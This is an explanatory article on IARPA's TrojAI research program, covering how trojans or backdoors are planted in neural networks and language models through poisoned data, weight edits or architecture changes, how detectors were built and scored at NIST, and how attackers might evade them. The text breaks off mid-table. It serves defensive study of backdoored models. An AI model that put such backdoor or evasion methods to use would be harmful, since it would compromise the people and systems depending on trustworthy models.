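# The IARPA TrojAI program and how the US government framed the threat of trojans in AI models

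## Neural network trojans and the TrojAI program

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, was a research program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds risky long-term research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2020 to 2024 IARPA paid teams of researchers to write software that could inspect a finished AI model and estimate the chance that someone had hidden a trojan in it. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. After an extension in 2022 the teams also worked on removing trojans. The program's staff and researchers published the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), a final report of about 400 pages.

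### Weights, training and the stop sign

The models in question are neural networks, which take their input as numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights w, adds a set of biases b, and applies a simple fixed function φ, so its output is φ(w × input + b). In a network that classifies images, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

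The weights are set automatically during training. A program repeatedly runs labeled examples through the network, measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The result is a list of millions of numbers, or billions in a large language model, and nobody can tell just by reading the list how the network will treat a given picture. Engineers therefore test a network by running it on a validation set, meaning examples kept out of training, and counting the right answers.

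A trojaned network can pass ordinary tests. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which invited researchers to apply to the program, gives the example of a network being trained to recognize traffic signs for a self-driving car. An adversary adds some pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". The network learns this false rule along with the ordinary signs. It still reads plain stop signs correctly, so testers don't notice anything wrong. But when the adversary puts a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, the car drives through the intersection. The sticky note is the trigger, meaning the pattern, phrase or situation that activates the trojan.

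The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it will appear during testing and reveal the trojan. The adversary also has to be able to produce it at will, or at least predict when it will appear. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives an example of the second kind, a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but has learned to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

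*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had already defined the attacker's goals formally, in terms of an honestly trained network F and the attacker's version F′. First, F′ must reach the accuracy the buyer requires on the buyer's validation set, which the attacker has never seen. Second, F′(x) must differ from F(x) for every input x that contains the trigger. The attacker chooses a specific output in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong output in an untargeted one.

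Trojans do not fire every time, so researchers measure their reliability by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan produces the attacker's intended behavior. If 100 stop signs carry the sticky note and the network reads 93 of them as speed limit signs, the ASR is 93%. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, the program's last manager, estimated that some of the program's own test models had an ASR of 90 to 95%.

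Besides using mislabeled pictures, an attacker can insert a trojan by editing a network's weights directly or by adding training pictures that have correct labels but contain a specially crafted pattern, according to the U.S. Army Research Office. Reese and colleagues add a rarer method, in which the attacker tampers with the network's architecture, for instance by replacing the function φ with a malicious version.

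### Data poisoning and adversarial examples

People often confuse trojans with data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Data poisoning is one way to insert a trojan, but an attacker can also use it simply to make a model perform badly. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the training data could get a chosen class misclassified 99% of the time. Such an attack is likely to be detected, because the model would do badly on a validation set and would not be deployed. The U.S. Army Research Office distinguished trojans, which have a specific effect, from general data poisoning, which makes the model broadly ineffective. IARPA has not always kept to this distinction. Its press announcement, *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), gives "backdoor" and "data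 poisoning" as other names for trojan attacks.

Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from trojans. An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a change to the input, sometimes too small for a person to see, that alters the model's answer. Evtimov and colleagues had designed stickers that made an untampered network misread stop signs, and Gu and colleagues contrasted their own attack with that one. While an attacker facing an untampered network has to use whatever odd pattern the search turns up, a trojan attacker picks the pattern first and trains the network to respond to it, so the pattern can be as ordinary as a sticky note.

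Reese and colleagues write that if a patch on a picture reliably changes a classifier's answer, the cause could be a trojan or an adversarial example. A network that consistently gets one class wrong because of poor training causes similar trouble. They describe false positives as a major issue throughout the program. The staff who built the test models made them as accurate as they could and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

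The U.S. Army Research Office thought trojans would probably still matter even if someone solved adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues had given a good reason to think so. Neural networks are meant to detect properties of an input and respond to them in special ways, so a fix that stopped them from making strange mistakes would not stop them from learning a rule that somebody taught them on purpose.

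### BadNets and the first detectors

The term "neural network trojan" is older than the research that led to TrojAI. Geigel used it as the title of a 2013 article, which *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) described a vendor who hides malicious functions in a network it sells. Reese and colleagues credit *BadNets*, from August 2017, with introducing backdoor attacks on image classifiers. The sticky note on the stop sign matches an experiment in that paper.

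Gu and colleagues began with a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of the training images, added one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, changed the labels, and retrained the network. They tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 99.9% of digits with the extra pixel.

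Next came road signs. The researchers trained a sign detector on a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs and made trojaned versions with three different triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The trojaned detectors labeled between 90 and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images stayed within three points of the honest detector's 90%, close enough to pass a test of overall accuracy. The averages do conceal a weak spot, since the version with the bomb trigger recognized only 76.3% of clean speed limit signs against 88.3% for the honest one, and a buyer who checked class by class might have asked why. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The trojaned detector labeled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.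 (They took the note down afterwards.)

A sticker also hides part of the sign, which could by itself confuse a detector. The researchers measured this effect in a second version of the attack, where the trigger was meant to produce any wrong label. The yellow square cut the average accuracy of a detector without the trojan from 90% to 82%. The trojaned detector's accuracy on the same kind of image was 1.3%, so nearly all of the damage came from its training.

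The last experiment tested transfer learning, the common practice of retraining part of a network that someone else has trained for a new task. The researchers retrained the final layers of the trojaned US detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The trojan survived in weakened form, with accuracy on signs with the trigger at 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network retrained from one without a trojan. When the researchers found the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplied the weights feeding them by 20 before retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, though accuracy on clean signs also dropped, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

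The *BadNets* attacker controls the training, but *Trojaning attack on neural networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that needs only a finished model and none of its training data. According to Reese and colleagues, the method works backward from the model to make a synthetic training set, designs a trigger that strongly activates particular neurons, and then fine-tunes the model on the synthetic data. The attacker can then pass the altered model on to other people.

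*Neural Cleanse*, published in 2019, was an early and influential trojan detector. For each of a network's output classes, it reconstructs the pattern that would trigger that class, then compares the patterns to decide whether the network has a backdoor. The U.S. Army Research Office considered this line of work relevant but insufficient for its needs, because such methods had looked for triggers at fixed pixels, such as a square in the lower left corner of the image. TrojAI was meant to detect triggers like a sticky note on a real sign, which appears in different parts of the frame and may appear at an angle or in poor light.

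### Agencies, teams and dates

IARPA dates from 2007, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was taking shape after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its model was DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for speculative research. According to its *our mission* page, IARPA hands its research results to the intelligence agencies and does not field technology itself. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, September 2026) describes a new scheme under which the agency takes submissions from companies until July 2027.

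On December 7, 2018, IARPA posted a draft of the TrojAI call and asked industry for comments by January 4, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA*. The draft already used the stop sign example, in which the adversary added "just a few" mislabeled pictures. The final version changed this to "potentially just a few". The added caution was reasonable, since the digit experiments in *BadNets* had shown the attack working with poisoned images at 10% of the training set. Later attacks have needed far less, and Reese and colleagues cite success with as little as 0.005% of the data in some settings.

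IARPA briefed potential applicants at a proposers' day on February 26, 2019, and the solicitation came out on May 2. The draft had an IARPA number, but the U.S. Army Research Office, which funds basic science, issued the final version in partnership with IARPA. An Army contracting office was to make the awards. Jeff Alstott was the program manager at IARPA, and Cliff Wang was his counterpart at the Army Research Office. Applicants had until May 31 to submit a short concept paper, and those invited to submit a full proposal had until July 25. The work was planned for one year, with an option for a second. The winners were to share code and meet by teleconference every week, working as a single team rather than competing. Their software would examine finished models, because the buyer of a model often cannot see how its maker trained it. For each model, it would output a probability that the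 model had a trojan.

Work began in 2020. In 2022 IARPA extended the program into a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and added mitigation, which means removing a trojan while reducing the model's normal performance as little as possible. AI changed a great deal in those years. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in the same month as the proposers' day. The solicitation asked applicants to start with networks that classified small images. By 2024 the test models included language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

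Four research teams, which the program called performers, took part to the end. The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), SRI International and the government contractor Peraton each led one. University researchers did much of the work, and the final report lists authors from Purdue, Indiana, Boston University and the University of California San Diego, among others. A separate test and evaluation team made the models and scored the performers' software on them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the testing, with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories as partners. In total, this team released 27 datasets containing 19,264 trained models, about half of them with trojans.

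The last of those datasets, a cybersecurity one, has the date December 2024 in its name, and the performers finished work that month. SIGNAL Media reported that it was still unclear at that point whether the final report would ever be made public. The report followed on January 23, 2026, and IARPA now links to it from the program's page.

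## The threat TrojAI set out to stop

In the first pages of the 2019 solicitation, TrojAI's designers specified who they were defending against and what the defender would have available. Those choices shaped both the test models and which trojans the program never studied.

### Where an attacker can act

The U.S. Army Research Office assumed an adversary who can interfere somewhere in the training pipeline, the steps from collecting data to delivering a working model, but it named no country or group. *Poison in the Well*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, names Chinese and Russian government hackers as likely attackers. They have already carried out many operations against ordinary software. The Army's omission matters little because software that examines a finished model does not use the attacker's identity, and where the attacker can get in is more important.

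The most familiar way to plant a trojan is through training data. An attacker can contribute to a data set gathered from the public without breaking into anything. Attackers can also plant a trojan in a published model, and it may pass into many of the products that developers make by retraining that model. The Army Research Office warned of vendors and model repositories that are "malicious, compromised or incompetent". "Incompetent" presumably covers a seller who unknowingly passes on someone else's trojan. An attacker can also alter a finished model while it is in storage at a vendor or on its way to the customer.

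Inserting a trojan takes little effort. In *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, a press release from Johns Hopkins APL, one of the program's test partners, research manager Mike Wolmetz recalled that a colleague had trained a backdoor into a copy of a popular vision network within hours. The network then classified people who wore the trigger as teddy bears. Tampering with a finished model has become easy too. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method by Li and colleagues that edits a language model's weights directly, using only 15 clean samples and poisoned versions of them. On models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, the attack success rate was often close to 100%, with a negligible loss of normal performance.

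The attacker wants the model to give a specific wrong answer when they choose, so the trigger has to be rare. If one photograph in a million contains the trigger, a buyer who tests the model on 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of including even one, and a single error among 10,000 would look like an ordinary mistake. A common trigger, such as a cloudy sky, would reveal the trojan and would also cause wrong answers when the attacker had no use for them.

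The program's designers narrowed the threat they considered further by requiring triggers to have a minimum size and to work from different angles and in different light. This was partly because fewer adversarial examples, which they feared would cause false alarms, would meet those conditions. These requirements suit an attacker who puts stickers on road signs, but they leave out one who can feed image files straight into a system. For that attacker, a single altered pixel may be enough, as it was in the *BadNets* experiment with handwritten digits.

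### What the buyer holds

The defender is someone who has just received a model. The Army Research Office wanted the performers' software to have roughly the access of a customer who had commissioned or bought an AI. The software would have the model's architecture (the layout of its layers and connections), weights, source code and compiled program, which security researchers call white-box access. It could also run the model on inputs and might get a few examples of ordinary data, but it would not get the training data, any record of how training had gone, or an input known to contain a trigger.

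Those gaps ruled out much of what researchers had already developed. One family of methods looks at how a network represents its training examples. Stop signs falsely labeled "speed limit" tend to form a separate cluster from real speed limit signs. This works well, but only for someone who has the training pictures. Another method checks a suspicious input for a trigger, which helps only after the attack has begun.

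Many of today's buyers lack white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights. Kristopher Reese confirmed to SIGNAL Media that the researchers had assumed this access when they developed one of their main techniques. Customers who download an open-weight model have the weights, but those who pay to send questions to a model on a company's servers don't, so the company would have to inspect the model itself or let an outside examiner do it.

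### The case for inspecting finished models

The Army Research Office argued that users could not rely on the obvious defenses, which are to keep attackers away from the training data, clean the data, and protect the trained model from tampering. Modern data sets can hold a billion items gathered from the public, too many to clean or monitor. Users who adapt a public model inherit its data problems, and trojans can survive the adaptation. Many users don't train the model at all. Since nobody could secure a supply chain this spread out, the program would start once the user had the complete model.

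The point about size holds for the largest data sets but is weak for the solicitation's example. One person spending five seconds on each of the 8,612 traffic sign images in *BadNets* would finish in about 12 hours. At the same pace, a billion images would take nearly 700 people a year. A reviewer who checked every image would still miss some attacks, since an attacker can poison a data set with correctly labeled pictures. Still, checking the data for a small, specialized model is practical if the buyer can get it.

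Usually the buyer can't, and this is the stronger part of the argument. It has also held up over time. Reese and colleagues cite work by Carlini, which Will Pearce presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2023, on poisoning the huge datasets that companies assemble from the web. Parts of such a dataset are hosted on many separate internet domains. When one of these domains expires, an attacker can buy it and change the files that developers continue to download from it. A checksum for each file (a short code computed from its contents), recorded when the dataset was assembled, would expose the change, but it wouldn't detect a page that was already poisoned by then.

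The evidence on adapted models is mixed. The *BadNets* trojan survived partial retraining in weakened form. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) took models trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them by continuing the training on a smaller set of Belgian signs. A trojan planted through poisoned data faded slowly, while one planted by editing the weights by hand disappeared after a single pass through the new data. These results support the solicitation's wording that trojans "can persist", but a buyer shouldn't assume that they will.

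The reasoning about tampering in storage or transit has a gap. A vendor can publish a checksum or digital signature for a model, as is routine for other software, and customers can use it to check whether anyone has changed the file. This does not protect them from a dishonest vendor, or one whose systems an attacker already controls, so the case for inspecting models still stands. But that case rests more on distrust of the vendor than on the risk of tampering during delivery.

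The solicitation called cleaning the data "impractical", while GCN's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019), a press summary that IARPA put on its own site, called it an "impossibility". "Impractical" is the defensible word, because a company that can't check every item can still refuse data from unknown sources, and each step of that kind leaves fewer trojans for an inspector to find. Kiran Karra, a research engineer at Johns Hopkins, told Johns Hopkins APL's press office that the AI supply chain "will probably always have holes". IARPA was still making the 2019 argument in almost the same words in its November 2024 fact sheet for the program.

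### What the program ruled out

The Army Research Office also said it would not fund methods that relied on side information, such as training logs, or on finding the training data. This assumes that the model's history is unknown, as when somebody downloads it from a stranger, but a government agency that commissions a model could require training records in the contract. By 2026, Reese and colleagues were advising organizations to check a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has handled it.

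Detectors also had to run without human judgment, though people could help develop them. Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) reported that the draft solicitation asked for tools able to scan roughly 1,000 AI systems a day without human interaction. This requirement suits a setting with many models and few analysts. It also helped keep the tests fair, because Reese and colleagues worried that teams who could study the test models themselves might work out the answers by hand. An agency about to put one model into a power plant, by contrast, could well have an analyst spend a month on it. The final report lists methods that explain their findings to a human operator among the work still to be done.

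The third banned approach that a newcomer might have tried was brute-force search, which means adding every possible trigger to an ordinary input and checking whether the model's answer changes. The ban was almost unnecessary, because even a color patch three pixels wide and three high has 27 values, each from 0 to 255, so there are about 10 to the power of 65 possible patches. The program allowed searches that use clues from the model's behavior to narrow the possibilities, and one of its two main families of detectors works that way.

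The program also excluded checking that a model exactly matches a trusted original. That makes sense for a custom-built model, which has no original, but a copy of a public model often has one, and comparing the two is then the easiest test available. Reese and colleagues report that detecting trojans became significantly easier when the test team made many models by fine-tuning a single source model, because a detector could look for odd behavior in the difference between the source and the altered copy.

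Finally, the performers were not to invent new attacks, including ones designed to evade detection, though the test team could adopt any that other researchers published. This rule kept public money from funding better attacks, but it relied on the assumption that published attacks would be as clever as a real adversary's.

### Whether the method of insertion matters

Software that worked only for a known method of inserting trojans was also out of scope. The Army Research Office did not expect the method to make much difference to detection. Whatever the method, the result is a model that behaves well until the trigger appears. If the method did matter, later test stages could vary it.

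The expectation was reasonable for any method that relies on a model's behavior, but it held less well for methods that look inside the model. Reese and colleagues report that the way trainers inserted the attacker's intended output significantly affected the performance of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect an active trojan from a language model's internal signals.

The best detection method also depended on whether a model was fine-tuned or trained from scratch. Weight analysis, which looks for a trojan in the statistics of the parameters, suited models that the test team had fine-tuned from an existing one. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets the trojan off, did better on models trained from scratch. Two models that misbehave in the same way can therefore need different detectors, and a buyer who doesn't know how a model was trained doesn't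 know which to trust.

### From a purchase to a download

The final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes almost the same scenario as in 2019, in which a third party develops a model and a procurement office has to validate it on arrival. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he hoped for an organization that would act as an "Underwriters Lab" for AI, after the American company that certifies the safety of electrical goods, so that the government could assess industry's models before acquiring them.

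The report also describes a threat from public repositories. On a site such as Hugging Face, an attacker can download a popular model, fine-tune a trojan into it, and upload the result under a similar name. The victim has no contract and no vendor to hold responsible. Careful users can defend themselves well by getting the model from its original maker. The attack works on people who don't look closely at the name, and they are also unlikely to run a trojan detector unless the repository runs it for them.

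Reese and colleagues also accept that an organization may accidentally train a trojan into its own model because it cannot validate everything it collects from the web. This changes the defender's position more than they acknowledge, because an organization that trained the model itself has the data, the logs and the earlier versions of the weights. The program's rules withheld all of these from the detectors, on the reasoning that a buyer would not have them. Reese and colleagues also argue that working on finished models requires no control over training and teaches researchers something about how networks work inside. These are sound reasons to study the problem, but they don't justify ignoring the training records when an organization has them. The program did explore the detection of poisoned data a little, although this was outside its initial scope.

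### Backdoors in the architecture

All the trojans the program built were in the weights. An attacker can also hide one in the architecture, which is usually defined in code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues published the first demonstration in 2022, three years after the solicitation. They compared their backdoor with two stored in the weights, and all three worked more than 90% of the time at first. The researchers then threw away the weights and trained the networks from scratch on photographs of faces. This removed both weight-based backdoors, but the one in the architecture still cut the network's accuracy to the level of random guessing whenever the trigger appeared.

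Reese and colleagues mention such attacks and then set them aside. Most models follow well-known published designs, they reason, so a supplier would have to justify any deviation, and checking the network's definition on receipt is relatively straightforward. (Their closing chapter nevertheless lists architectural modifications among the things that the program explored, which is hard to square with this.)

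Small deviations from published designs are normal, and people seldom verify them. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out that the version of ResNet18, a common image classifier, in one widely used software library differs from both the original paper and a popular community version. A buyer would soon find it tedious to demand a justification for every deviation.

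Langford and colleagues also tested whether people can spot a backdoor by reading the code. They gave 11 machine learning students and researchers two minutes with each network definition and warned them that it might contain one. The participants found the backdoor in 37% of the definitions that had one and voiced suspicions about 40% of the clean ones. Language models did better than the people. Two minutes is short, and Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal.

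Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers more time in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. Their 14 participants, mostly PhD students, had 15 minutes to compare a clean and a tampered version of the code for each of two models that process both images and text. Nobody raised a security concern. When asked which version they preferred, 8 participants chose the tampered one for one model and 10 chose it for the other. After an explicit warning and five more minutes, one participant found a backdoor in one of the two models. This group was also small, but the conditions favored the reviewers because they were given only the relevant files.

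Neither study quite tests the check that Reese and colleagues have in mind. A program that compares two files line by line would have immediately found every change, which made up only 1 to 1.5% of each file in Briglia and colleagues' study. But the comparison helps only if the buyer knows which copy is unaltered, and the participants' preferences suggest that the code alone won't reveal this. The check is therefore as easy as the final report describes when the buyer has a trusted copy, but no such copy exists for a new or custom design.

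Reading the source code can also miss the attack completely. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute in London, describes backdoors that a compromised tool adds after the code has been reviewed, while converting the model into the form in which it will run. The buyer would have to examine the converted model, where simple inspection catches an obvious extra branch but often misses logic scattered across many layers. TrojAI had good reason to concentrate on weights, which were the harder scientific problem. But a buyer might run a TrojAI detector, get a reassuring result, and never make the separate check that the program relied on.

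### Insiders and attackers who adapt

An attacker can also change a model after it has been inspected. An insider at the vendor poses no special difficulty, because a detector works the same way whoever planted the trojan, but an insider at the buyer's own organization can wait until the model has passed and then alter it. Reese and colleagues take this threat seriously. Insiders start with valid passwords and know the systems, and the report mentions an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he would like to see an "anti-virus" system or "firewall" for models already in use, since a break-in could lead to malicious changes. Recording a checksum when the model passes inspection would catch the simplest version of this attack, provided that the insider couldn't alter the record too.

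An attacker who knows the detector is harder to defend against. The Army Research Office wanted the performers to publish their source code under a permissive license so that anyone could use it. An attacker could therefore run the detector on a trojaned model and keep adjusting the model until the detector no longer flagged it. The ban on developing evasive attacks meant that the program would face such an attacker only if someone else had described one. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that they explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent and leave triggers that adapt to defenses for future research.

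They also leave cryptographically secure trojans for the future. As Childress and colleagues recount, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can edit weights so that they are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones, meaning that no efficient program can tell them apart. This contradicts the 2019 plan's assumption that full access to the weights would be enough to find a trojan, given sufficient ingenuity.

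The program's position is that inspection was always just one safeguard. Reese and colleagues call for defenses at every stage of the supply chain, including careful sourcing of data, filtering of inputs while a model runs, and continuous monitoring. Filtering can help against an attacker who has beaten the detector, because the trigger must eventually arrive in an input, but it does little against an insider who can switch the filter off. As a defense against insiders, the report cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which repeatedly rebuilds its computing environments so that unauthorized changes don't last, and limits each employee to the systems their job requires.

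## How a test round was built and scored

Testing a trojan detector requires models that are already known to be clean or trojaned. NIST and its partners made these models in batches called rounds, each covering one kind of AI task. Round 1, which ran in the summer of 2020, is the easiest to follow because it stayed close to the first stage outlined in the 2019 solicitation.

### Building the models

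NIST staff invented traffic signs, pasted them onto photographs of roads, and trained 1,200 networks to sort the signs into five classes. They varied the weather, viewing angle, sign position and many other features of the pictures so that the networks would learn to cope with such changes. The round's documentation, *image-classification-jun2020*, reports that the networks were more than 99% accurate on ordinary images. Half of the networks had a trojan, triggered by a polygon of one random color on the face of the sign.

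To learn what makes a trojan hard to find, the staff also varied the network architecture (three well-known ones), the size of the trigger (about 6% or about 20% of the sign), and the share of images they poisoned in the target class (about 10% or about half). NIST plotted the detectors' scores and found no pattern for any of the three. The smallest trigger in this round covered roughly 2% of the sign, so the results don't show whether very small triggers are harder to find.

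NIST left many of the networks it trained out of the test rounds. A model had to meet set levels of accuracy and attack success rate, and staff kept those that fell short, along with spares, in a separate collection. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the collection's catalog entry, warns that the models may be badly trained. Across the whole program, the leftover models numbered 28,235, more than the program released, and 15,464 of them came from a single text round in March 2021.

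### Public, test and holdout sets

NIST divided the 1,200 models of Round 1 into three sets. The training set had 1,000 labeled models that anyone could download and use to build a detector. NIST kept the other 200 on its own machines, half as a test set and half as a holdout set.

Keeping these models on its own machines stopped the teams from working out answers by hand, but it also made their work harder. Research code usually runs with its author nearby to fix it, and here it had to run unattended on someone else's computer.

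Teams could still tailor their detectors to hidden test models, because each published score revealed a little about those models. A team could submit a new version of its detector roughly every 12 hours. If it kept only the changes that improved its score, after a few dozen attempts it might have a detector that worked only on those 100 models. The holdout set was meant to catch this. At first, NIST ran it at the end of a round, on the detectors that had already passed. Later, the program left all its rounds open, and the staff ran the holdout set whenever they saw a need.

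### Running a detector at NIST

Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file holding a program and all the software it depends on, and shared it with NIST's account through Google Drive. Government policy did not allow outside computers to connect to the test machine, so the machine checked the account about every ten minutes. Because NIST was running outside code on a government system, it ran each container in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, with the network switched off. Each team also had to name a contact at its institution whom NIST could reach if the software did anything odd.

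NIST's *Submission*, the instructions for teams, describes the test. The server started the container once for each model and gave it the model file and a few examples of ordinary inputs. The container had to return the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had a trojan. If it crashed or ran out of time, NIST filled in 0.5. The detector's temporary folder was empty at the start of each run, so the detector could not carry over what it learned from other test models. The U.S. Army Research Office had asked for this restriction in 2019, and it fits a buyer who has only one model to check.

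NIST suppressed everything that a container printed while it ran on the test set, because a team could have used the printout to extract details of the hidden models. The server also withheld files that would reveal the answers. NIST's *cyber-pe-aug2024* says that, for this reason, only some of each model's files were available during testing in a later round on malware. Teams could debug their software on a second server, which ran it on a couple of public models. NIST's *System Architecture* gives that server's time limit as 30 minutes.

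Sometimes the detectors received more than the buyer in the 2019 scenario would have had. In Round 10, NIST also gave them the clean dataset into which its staff had inserted the triggers. A buyer would have that dataset only if the vendor had trained on a public one and said which.

The Army Research Office had also considered requiring detectors to identify which class a trojan attacked and which class it produced. With five classes there are 20 such pairs, and the detector would have given a probability for each. Under the instructions for Rounds 1 to 10, detectors had to give only the one number per model. From Round 9, a detector also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of models, so that other people could adapt it after the program ended.

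### The log score

The Army Research Office chose the log score, also called cross-entropy, to mark the answers. Let y be 1 if the model is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and let p be the probability that the detector gave. The penalty for that model is

−(y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a poisoned model the second term vanishes, so an answer of 0.9 costs −ln 0.9, or 0.105. For a clean model the first term vanishes, and the same answer costs −ln 0.1, or 2.303, about 22 times as much. The detector's score is the average penalty over all the models, and lower is better. A detector that knows nothing and always answers 0.5 scores 0.693.

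A detector does best under this rule by reporting its actual estimate of the probability. Suppose that 70% of the models with a certain warning sign are poisoned. If the detector answers 0.7 for all of them, its average penalty is 0.611. If it answers 0.9, the penalty rises to 0.765, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

The goal for each stage was a score halfway between guessing and perfect detection, which is 0.347 when half the test set is poisoned. For example, a detector that always answers either 0.89 or 0.11 and is right 89% of the time scores almost exactly 0.347. A detector that is right equally often but has poorly calibrated confidence gets a worse score.

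Five containers from four teams met the goal on the Round 1 test set, and NIST then ran them on the holdout set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that IceTorch scored 0.225 and 0.233 with two versions of its detector, and Perspecta scored 0.281. Trojaicy and Cassandra-XF missed the goal, scoring 0.399 and 0.414. NIST declared the round complete and told participants that "we collectively haven't over-fit the test dataset".

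That was a generous reading, given that two of the five containers had passed on the test set and failed on fresh models. Chance could explain some of this. With only 100 models, the 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.1 on either side of each score, so the two containers that failed might have passed and Perspecta's, which passed, might have failed.

NIST told participants that a software bug had left two of the 100 test models, and two of the public ones, labeled "poisoned" with no trigger inside. If a flawless detector had given each of those two test models a 0.01 probability of being poisoned, the wrong labels would have added about 0.09 to its score, a quarter of the allowance. The bug did not affect the holdout set.

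### Why the program moved to ROC-AUC

The early detectors were better at telling poisoned models from clean ones than at estimating their confidence, and the log score penalized poor estimates heavily. A detector that is right about 90 models out of 100 and always answers 0.99 or 0.01 scores 0.470 and fails. Clipping its answers to between 0.1 and 0.9 lowers the score to 0.325, which passes, without changing any verdict. Without clipping, a single answer of exactly 1 on a clean model would in theory receive an infinite penalty. The teams soon learned to clip, and they spent a good deal of time adjusting their probabilities, which did not help them find more trojans.

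Kulp-McDowall (2020) announced in *Round 3 is Now Live!* that the leaderboard would also show the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the answer and the truth. An answer of 0.9 for a clean model scores 0.81, and the worst possible score is 1. Ranking entries by it would have made the penalty for a confident error much smaller while still rewarding honest probabilities. But the program gave it little weight, and the table described in *Results*, NIST's guide to the leaderboard, still picked each team's best entry by its log score.

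The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure for detection. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1.0. The Round 1 holdout set had 50 models of each kind, which makes 2,500 pairs of one poisoned and one clean model. IceTorch's better entry had a ROC-AUC of 0.9708, equivalent to putting 2,427 of those pairs in the right order. Because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the detector's numbers, a team gains nothing by clipping them.

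The new measure, ROC-AUC, has a weakness that matters to a buyer, because someone still has to choose a threshold for rejecting models. A detector that gave every clean model 0.98 and every poisoned one 0.99 would score a perfect 1.0, yet a procurement office that rejected everything above 0.5 would reject every model. NIST did send each team a table of its correct and false alarms at every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which is the information needed to choose one. ROC-AUC was the better measure for a research program, where the main question was whether a method had found any signal at all.

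Neither measure shows how well a detector would work on other kinds of models. NIST warned that a leaderboard score applied only to the dataset behind it and did not indicate a detector's general quality.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

How NIST made the models mattered as much as how it scored the answers, because two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights end up with very different final weights. A detector that compares them weight by weight will find differences everywhere and can't tell which ones a trojan caused.

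Fine-tuning changes a network's weights only slightly, so when the staff fine-tuned many models from one known source, a detector could subtract the source's weights and examine the small differences.

NIST therefore trained models from scratch where practical. The object detection rounds, which began in 2022, were among the first to start from public models. All the large language models were fine-tuned versions of public ones, because training even a small language model from scratch takes so much computing. In the first language model round, half of the models used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and stores the change in a small add-on file. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the teams received the original and the add-on as separate files. This let a detector examine the change directly, without subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned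 ones.

The test team considered models trained from scratch a harder and more realistic test. They are certainly harder, and they are realistic for the case the program began with, in which a vendor builds a custom model for a customer. But a trojaned copy of a popular model on a public repository is a fine-tuned model, and the victim can often find out which model it came from, so the easier test is the realistic one in that case. The harder test still matters for a buyer whose vendor won't say which model it started from.

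### The 2019 plan and the rounds that ran

The solicitation included a table of six example stages, and the Army Research Office said it would settle the details as the program went along. The table below compares those stages with five of the rounds NIST ran.

| Stage or round | Public models | Hidden test models | Share with a trojan | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, stage 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 50% | Images |
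| Plan, stage 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | Images |
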